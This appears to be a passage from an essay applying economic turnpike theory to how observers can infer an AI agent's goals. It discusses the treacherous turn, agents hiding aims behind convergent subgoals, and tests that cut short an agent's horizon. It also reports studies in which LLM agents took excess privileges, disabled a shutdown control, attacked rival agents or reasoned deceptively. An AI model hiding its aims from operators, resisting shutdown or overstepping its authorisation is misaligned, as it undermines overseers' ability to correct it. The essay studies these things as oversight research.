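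An observer learns more from agents that sometimes choose worse actions, if they make large mistakes less often than small ones. In a standard model of such agents, an action that is about 2.7 times as likely as another is worth one unit more. The observer learns these differences, but not how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left. An observer who knows the reward for one action in every state can remove this ambiguity. In a model of when to replace bus engines, for example, the known reward is the cost of a new engine. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result to more general state and action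 spaces over a finite horizon, where rewards for events that never occur also remain unknown.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit this kind of behaviour over a finite horizon. However we assign values to each state at each date before the end, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. The chaotic growth path in the section on patience also came from choosing the values first and then finding rewards to fit them.

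Most of these results assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state it could reach. Someone who watches only the middle of a single long plan knows much less. One simple reward function that fits the observations rewards holding goods in turnpike proportions, but an observer who inferred it would be mistaking the means for the end. Arbital gives the similar example of concluding that airline passengers must enjoy buying plane tickets. The mistake could be serious if developers used the inferred rewards to train another system. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives a simple example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to severe misalignment.

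### Shared paths and hidden aims

In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI system also changes course late. It cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. It may have hidden these aims to keep its operators from changing them or shutting it down. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also gives a reason that involves no pretence. A system may do best by trading and cooperating until it is strong enough to get more of what it wants by other means.

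An agent on a turnpike changes course because time is running out. Until then it takes the best route to its target, and it would take the same route if it had announced the target on the first day. An agent planning a treacherous turn waits until it has enough power, so we can distinguish the two cases in principle. A later final date would postpone the turnpike agent's closing phase but wouldn't hold back the treacherous agent. Doubling an agent's stock could bring on a treacherous turn, but in Radner's model the planner just does everything on twice the scale and leaves the turnpike at the same time as before.

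An agent on a turnpike may also want to hide its aim. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals*, an essay on the same website, argues that this may be easy because so much of the agent's behaviour would be the same whatever its aim. Someone who sees a farmer plough, sow and weed can conclude that the farmer is growing crops, but not whether the farmer will eat or sell them. The essay adds that the more easily one resource can replace another, the less an agent's choice between them reveals. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency probably plans some small purchases nearby. If every shop accepted dollars, we couldn't infer even this from the money she carried.

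Years of harmless accumulation are therefore weak evidence of a harmless goal, even if the agent has hidden nothing.

### What reveals a goal early

An observer can often recognise a running goal from the start, from what the agent consumes or from its stocks. The wheat lover and the sheep lover never hold similar stocks. In the two-good economy, the gap between two patient planners who consume different goods is only 4 percentage points, but it doesn't fade. An observer whose measurements have a random error of 10 points can reduce the error to 1 point by averaging 100 of them.

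An observer can also learn about an agent's goal from how fast it approaches the turnpike. The owner of the heated room in the section on control wants it 4 degrees warmer than the street, but settles for 2 because of the cost. An owner who wants 6 degrees and minds the cost of heating twice as much also settles for 2. After one unit of time, 24% of the initial gap remains for the first owner and 29% for the second, so an observer who sees the room warm up can tell them apart. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) proves that, for a class of similar problems, if we fix the cost of control, an agent's response to each state over a finite horizon uniquely determines its running cost.

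An observer can see an investor's attitude to risk on the first day too, from the share of their wealth in risky assets. But the observer can't tell from this share whether the investor wants the money for paperclips or diamonds.

If the horizon is short, there is no shared middle phase. With three periods to go, the planners in the two-good economy need stocks that differ by 6.5 points from the start. An observer can therefore learn about an agent's end goals by giving it short tasks, although the agent may have other goals when it plans further ahead.

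Irreversible choices can reveal an agent's goal even when the end is far away. Suppose an agent has to give up one of two mines for good, and only one contains an ore it needs for its goal. If it can't get the ore elsewhere, it will keep that mine even if it won't need the ore for a century. Refusing to make an irreversible change can also reveal a goal. An agent that leaves a valuable forest standing while it gathers wood everywhere else probably wants something that cutting down the forest would spoil.

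Designers can sometimes create such choices on purpose. In research on goal recognition, *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines an environment's "worst-case distinctiveness" as the length of the longest opening that plans for two different goals can share, which is the most steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. Designers who want goals to be clear early try to reduce this number, for instance by closing a corridor that leads to several exits. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the approach to agents that don't plan optimally, including some that discount hyperbolically. On a turnpike, the number increases with the horizon, and closing the shared route means giving up the fastest growth.

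### Testing the end of the horizon

A more direct test is to shorten the time the agent has left. An agent in the two-good economy that has 100 units of each good would normally make 200 of each. If it learns that only one period remains, it makes 250 units of good 1 or 333 of good 2, depending on which it wants. Esteve and colleagues similarly isolate the cost of the closing phase by starting a finite plan at the turnpike. In the simplest control problem, an agent that starts there with a target of 5 starts moving at a speed of 0.0005 if it has 10 units of time left, and at 0.5 if it has 3.

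The test works only if the agent believes that the end is real. An agent that makes only good 1 can't produce anything afterwards, because both activities need good 2. Suppose that ten more periods will follow if the announcement is false. By making both goods now, the agent could then end up with about 358,000 units of good 1 instead of 250. If it values every unit equally, it should keep making both goods unless it is more than about 99.99% sure that the end has come. A slightly doubtful agent with the opposite target would also make both goods, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart, even though neither was trying to deceive anyone.

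A convincing test can still mislead if actions have different consequences in it than in reality. Suppose all the workers find new jobs when the agent closes a factory in the test, but half of them would stay unemployed in reality. An observer can then learn nothing from the agent's choices in the test about how it values unemployment. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if rewards depend on the outcomes of actions, even unlimited data from one environment may place no limit on the rewards for actions that work differently in another.

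Observing the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that, if the effects of actions differ enough between these environments, the inferred rewards will also work in a new one, even if they are not exactly the agent's. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that, when agents interact, observing a single pair of strategies may not be enough to find rewards that reproduce even one player's best responses.

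The agent's options in the test must also include what it wants. If an agent that wants paperclips can choose only between shoes and electricity, its choice may reveal very little. Even a real closing phase may be uninformative, since some agents use up everything at the end only because they place no value on what is left. The replanning agent that always postpones its final date never reveals its target through its actions, but anyone who could read its plans would find the target at the end of every one.

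## Which assumptions might AI agents break?

An observer can use turnpike theory to predict when an agent's goal will become apparent, but only if the agent is on a turnpike. The theorems assume a great deal about the agent's technology, resources, rivals and ability to plan. Earlier sections dealt with impatience, attitudes to risk, and goods that don't help to make other goods. AI agents could also break other assumptions, but only some of these violations would remove the turnpike.

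### Changing technology

Radner's proof uses the same growth factor and the same turnpike prices in every period. An AI agent that does research would change both.

Changes the planner foresees do little to weaken turnpike theorems, because a proof can compare the best plans with one another instead of with a fixed path. In 1976, McKenzie derived turnpike theorems for a model that varies over time and need not have a balanced growth path. Keeler found that if producers can substitute inputs smoothly enough, long efficient paths stay close to each other most of the time even though the technology changes. The path they share is hard to compute because it depends on future techniques as well as present ones.

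Suppose everyone in the two-good economy knows that new techniques will arrive on a certain date. Making a unit of good 1 will then take 0.1 units of good 1 and 0.3 of good 2, and making a unit of good 2 will take 0.2 units of each. With these techniques, the economy can grow 2.5-fold per period at a 2:3 mix. Any planner with many periods left after the change needs this mix when the techniques arrive, so good 1 must make up 40% of the stock on that date. This requires a share of 54% one period earlier, 48% two periods earlier and 51% three periods earlier. These planners therefore move from the old 1:1 mix to the new one at the same time, even if their targets differ.

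A planner who learns of the change only when it happens still holds a 1:1 mix and has to leave a third of its good 1 idle. It ends up with 19% less than a planner who prepared, whichever good it wants.

An agent may also expect better techniques without knowing which ones. According to the survey by Kolokoltsov and Yang, the usual theorem for random settings limits the expected number of periods that the best plan spends away from the turnpike, and this limit doesn't depend on the horizon. Some of these theorems allow the odds to change over time. But the planner has to know the odds, and nobody has a list of possible scientific discoveries with a probability for each. Two agents with the same goal may prepare for different discoveries because they expect different ones.

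### Increasing returns

In von Neumann's model, doubling all inputs doubles all outputs. An AI agent that doubles its inputs may more than double its outputs, because designing a robot or training a model takes the same resources whether the agent makes one copy or a million.

Increasing returns undermine the proofs because the argument for turnpike prices requires that any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. Half a chip factory may produce nothing, so building half of one can be worse than building a whole one or none.

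For example, suppose an agent values every unit of consumption equally, has a discount factor of 0.9, and can earn 5% per period on its savings. It can also buy a single factory, which costs 40 units and yields 15 units in every later period. On the day of purchase, the factory is worth 135 units to the agent. If the agent starts with 14.4 units, it saves for 21 periods and buys the factory. If it starts with 14.3 units, it consumes everything immediately. At a discount factor of 0.94, the agent saves for the factory if it starts with more than about 0.06 units.

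Skiba (1978) and Dechert and Nishimura (1983) studied the critical stocks mentioned in the section on patience, using growth models where returns first increase and then diminish. These stocks matter only for impatient agents. A patient enough agent builds up to the same high stock from any positive starting stock, so the turnpike result still holds for it.

Increasing returns can also create several turnpikes. If each type of robot takes fewer resources to build as an agent builds more of that type, two agents with the same goal may keep building different types because they started with different ones. And if returns never stop increasing, a larger economy can always grow faster than a smaller one, so there is no highest growth factor and no von Neumann path. An agent in such an economy has even more reason to gather resources early, but the theorems no longer identify which ones.

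### Scarce natural resources

The von Neumann economy never runs short of anything it can't produce. When a real economy runs short of such a resource, the effect depends on whether the resource renews itself.

Suppose an agent has one machine and a million tonnes of metal, and wants to make as many paperclips as possible by a final date. In each period, a machine can turn one tonne of metal into either a copy of itself or a tonne of paperclips. If the metal were unlimited, the agent would keep doubling its machines until the last period or two. With limited metal, every extra machine leaves less for paperclips, so the agent builds only as many as it needs to use up the metal in time. It needs about 66,800 machines if it has 30 periods, but only about 1,010 if it has 1,000 periods.

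A longer horizon therefore leads this agent to build fewer machines, whereas in the turnpike theorems it leads to more growth. The agent with 1,000 periods also finishes building after 10 and makes paperclips for the other 990, so an observer can infer its goal from its actions during 99% of the plan. Scarcity, rather than compound growth, still gives the agent a strong reason to take metal from others, because each extra tonne gives it almost a tonne of paperclips.

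A resource that renews itself, such as sunlight, limits what an agent can do in each period rather than in total. The turnpike can then be a constant state, as it is in the one-good economy, where the workforce is fixed. Agents with different running goals, like the wheat lover and the sheep lover, may hold different stocks in that state.

At the speeds Binder calculated, an economy could reach such limits quickly. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, which allows only 44 doublings, or 44 years of growth if the economy's use of power doubles every year. Expanding into space would not keep up this pace for long. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume an agent can reach grows at most with the cube of time. It can grow eightfold between year 100 and year 200, while an economy that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years.

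### Goals with a limit

Radner's planner always wants more, but most tasks people give AI agents today, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight, can be finished.

Suppose an agent in the original two-good economy has 100 units of each good and wants 10,000 of each. The economy can double every period, so the agent can reach that goal in seven periods. If it doesn't need the goods until period 100, it can do nothing for 93 periods and then grow as fast as possible, or grow by 4.7% per period throughout. Either plan achieves the goal, so the goal doesn't determine what the agent does before period 100.

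This slack disappears if the agent wants to reach its target as soon as possible. *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem* (Panek, 2021) considers a planner who minimises the time needed to reach fixed amounts of every good. The value-loss argument still works, because losing value delays reaching the target. In an economy that doubles every period, a plan that keeps only 77% of the attainable value in each of eight periods arrives about three periods late. Panek had already shown that the number of periods a minimal-time plan spends away from the turnpike has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the target.

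The newer theorem is more exact. If the quickest plan reaches the turnpike at least two periods before the end, it stays exactly on the turnpike until the last period, when it may leave to meet the target. As in Radner's theorem, every other pattern of production must make a loss at turnpike prices. The target must also exceed the starting stock of every good, and its proportions must be fairly close to those of the turnpike. For instance, in an economy that doubles along a 1:1 path, the target may contain at most twice as much of one good as of the other. Panek also assumes there is only one quickest plan. If there are several, at least one stays on the turnpike in this way.

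An agent that doesn't mind waiting may still have a reason to act quickly. Suppose it faces a 1% risk of permanent shutdown in every period. It has a 93% chance of surviving to reach its target if it grows as fast as possible, but a 37% chance if it takes the full 100 periods. An agent that wants 10,000 units still has no use for 20,000, except as insurance against losing some.

### Rivals

A single planner controls everything in Radner's economy. AI agents share the world with people, companies and other AI agents.

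A turnpike result can still hold with many agents if they all trade and none of them steals. In 1982 Truman Bewley proved that a competitive economy with many households and firms converges to a stationary state if the households are equally patient and patient enough. The market outcome maximises a weighted sum of the households' utilities, as if one planner had chosen it. The weights depend on wealth, so the stationary state depends on who owned what at the start. Yano later showed that initial ownership of capital matters less as households become more patient.

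When agents can affect one another other than through prices, each agent's best plan depends on what the others do. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration* (Fershtman and Muller, 1984) studies rival firms whose profits depend on their own capital and on their competitors'. It gives conditions under which the firms' capital stocks converge to one particular point, whatever stocks they start with. *A Turnpike Theory for Infinite Horizon Open-Loop Competitive Processes* (1994) proves convergence for a wider class of games. Its main condition is, roughly, that each player's payoff depends more strongly on its own choices than on the other players' choices.

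Recent papers have proved turnpike results for games with finite horizons. In *Turnpike Property of Nonzero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Sun, Wu and Yuan (2026) showed that in a class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the equilibrium stays exponentially close to a fixed solution for most of a long game. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar result for any number of players under random disturbances. Its turnpike is an equilibrium of the game in which each player minimises its long-run average cost.

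In these equilibria, the players choose whole plans at the start. Rivals who can watch one another's stocks may behave differently. For one class of games, *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that players who react to current stocks act like players who commit to a plan but have a different discount rate. When players share a resource that can run out, those who react conserve less of it. A patient agent among such rivals may therefore behave like an impatient one, because others may use whatever it saves.

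Agents that can seize one another's stocks have to divide their effort between growing, taking and defending. Suppose two agents hold 100 units each and look only one period ahead. Each puts part of its stock into production, which doubles it, and spends the rest on weapons, which last one period. They then split the total output in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each spends 50 units on weapons and ends with 100 units, the same as it started with. If neither had armed, both would have 200. But an agent that cuts its weapons to 40 units while the other keeps 50 ends with about 98.

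Both agents arm whether they want paperclips or diamonds, so they converge on a means. But arms add nothing to growth, and how many each agent needs depends on its rival.

### Do current AI agents take more than they need?

The theorems describe optimal or near-optimal plans. Nobody has shown that trained AI systems make such plans over long horizons. Researchers have instead tested the simpler question of whether language-model agents take more authority or resources than a task requires.

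*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Any of the six could do the job, but three were high-privilege tools, which carried more authority than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the model could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed with a temporary error. Six models used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones in more than 30% of tasks, and three did so in less than 10%. Errors made models more likely to switch to a high-privilege tool early. For example, GPT-5.2 chose one first in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

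Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of authority. The labels lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels with irrelevant information had no such effect. But on most models, the agents mainly put off using a powerful tool until each modest one had failed once, even though calling any modest tool again would have worked. Agents seeking authority for later use would have had no reason to avoid the tools labelled as powerful. The results fit better with agents looking for the easiest way past an error.

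*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether agents take a forbidden shortcut because it is useful. Ten models attempted seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times. The table gives the results for six of the versions.

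| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 17.6% |

Over all eight versions, the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate fell from 8.1% to 0.5% when the shortcut was useless, which supports the idea behind instrumental convergence that agents pursue a means because it helps them reach a goal. But the agents used the shortcuts to finish their current task, usually after trying the official procedure. Wiedermann-Möller and his co-authors found no direct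 evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether AI agents seek power without an obstacle provoking them. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer for 2,800 tasks, and another model judged whether the agents had gone beyond what each task required. After a correction based on human checks, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.56% across the models. Before the correction, the average score was 0.87% for unnecessary acquisition of resources and 2.38% for unauthorised changes to the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, partly because it got confused and started later tasks before anyone had assigned them.

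These rates are low partly because the judges didn't count unneeded administrator rights if using them was standard practice, whereas the tool experiments counted almost any unnecessary authority. The sessions were also short, with ten tasks of at most 25 turns each. Azarm and her co-authors suggest that instrumental convergence may need days or weeks to emerge, as an agent's control over its environment builds up.

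Reinforcement learning rewards success, but it may not make such behaviour steadily more common. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* found that the share of answers with power-seeking or deceptive reasoning rose from 25.0% before preliminary preference training to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The study tested one small model on 76 written scenarios, and the two judge models agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak.

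*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials in which two agents were running out of energy and could attack or share. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Four other models never attacked with either prompt. GPT-4o's behaviour depended so much on the wording that it is hard to explain as the best plan for a fixed goal.

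Agents also have trouble managing resources that have to last. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent had a limited budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and stopped working when it ran out. The larger models used more than they gained, even when they were charged no more per token than smaller models. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents ran the finances of a simulated company. The company survived to the end in only 16% of runs, and five of the eleven models never had a run in which it did. Human experts used 3.4% of their actions to raise money but raised \$207 million, compared with \$92 million for the models. Newer models may do better, but these failures show that an agent can have a strong reason to build up resources and still do it badly.

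### Why long tasks don't imply long plans

Evaluators often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Task length is different from planning horizon. An agent that repairs a large program can run tests after every change and use the results to choose its next step, so it may finish a job that would take a person a week without looking more than a few steps ahead. Conversely, someone can spend an afternoon choosing a 30-year mortgage, which is a short task with a long horizon.

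To measure how far ahead an agent plans, researchers would need a choice with an early loss and a later gain. The economy that can leave an 8% growth path for a 10% one offers such a choice, since switching makes the planner better off only after about 24 years. Researchers could put an agent in charge of this economy and vary the final date. An agent that plans to the end should switch if it has 30 years and stay put if it has 20. If it stays put even with 200 years, it is either looking less than 24 years ahead or planning badly. The agent should have to discover the growth rates itself, because a model may do the calculation only when it is given the numbers.
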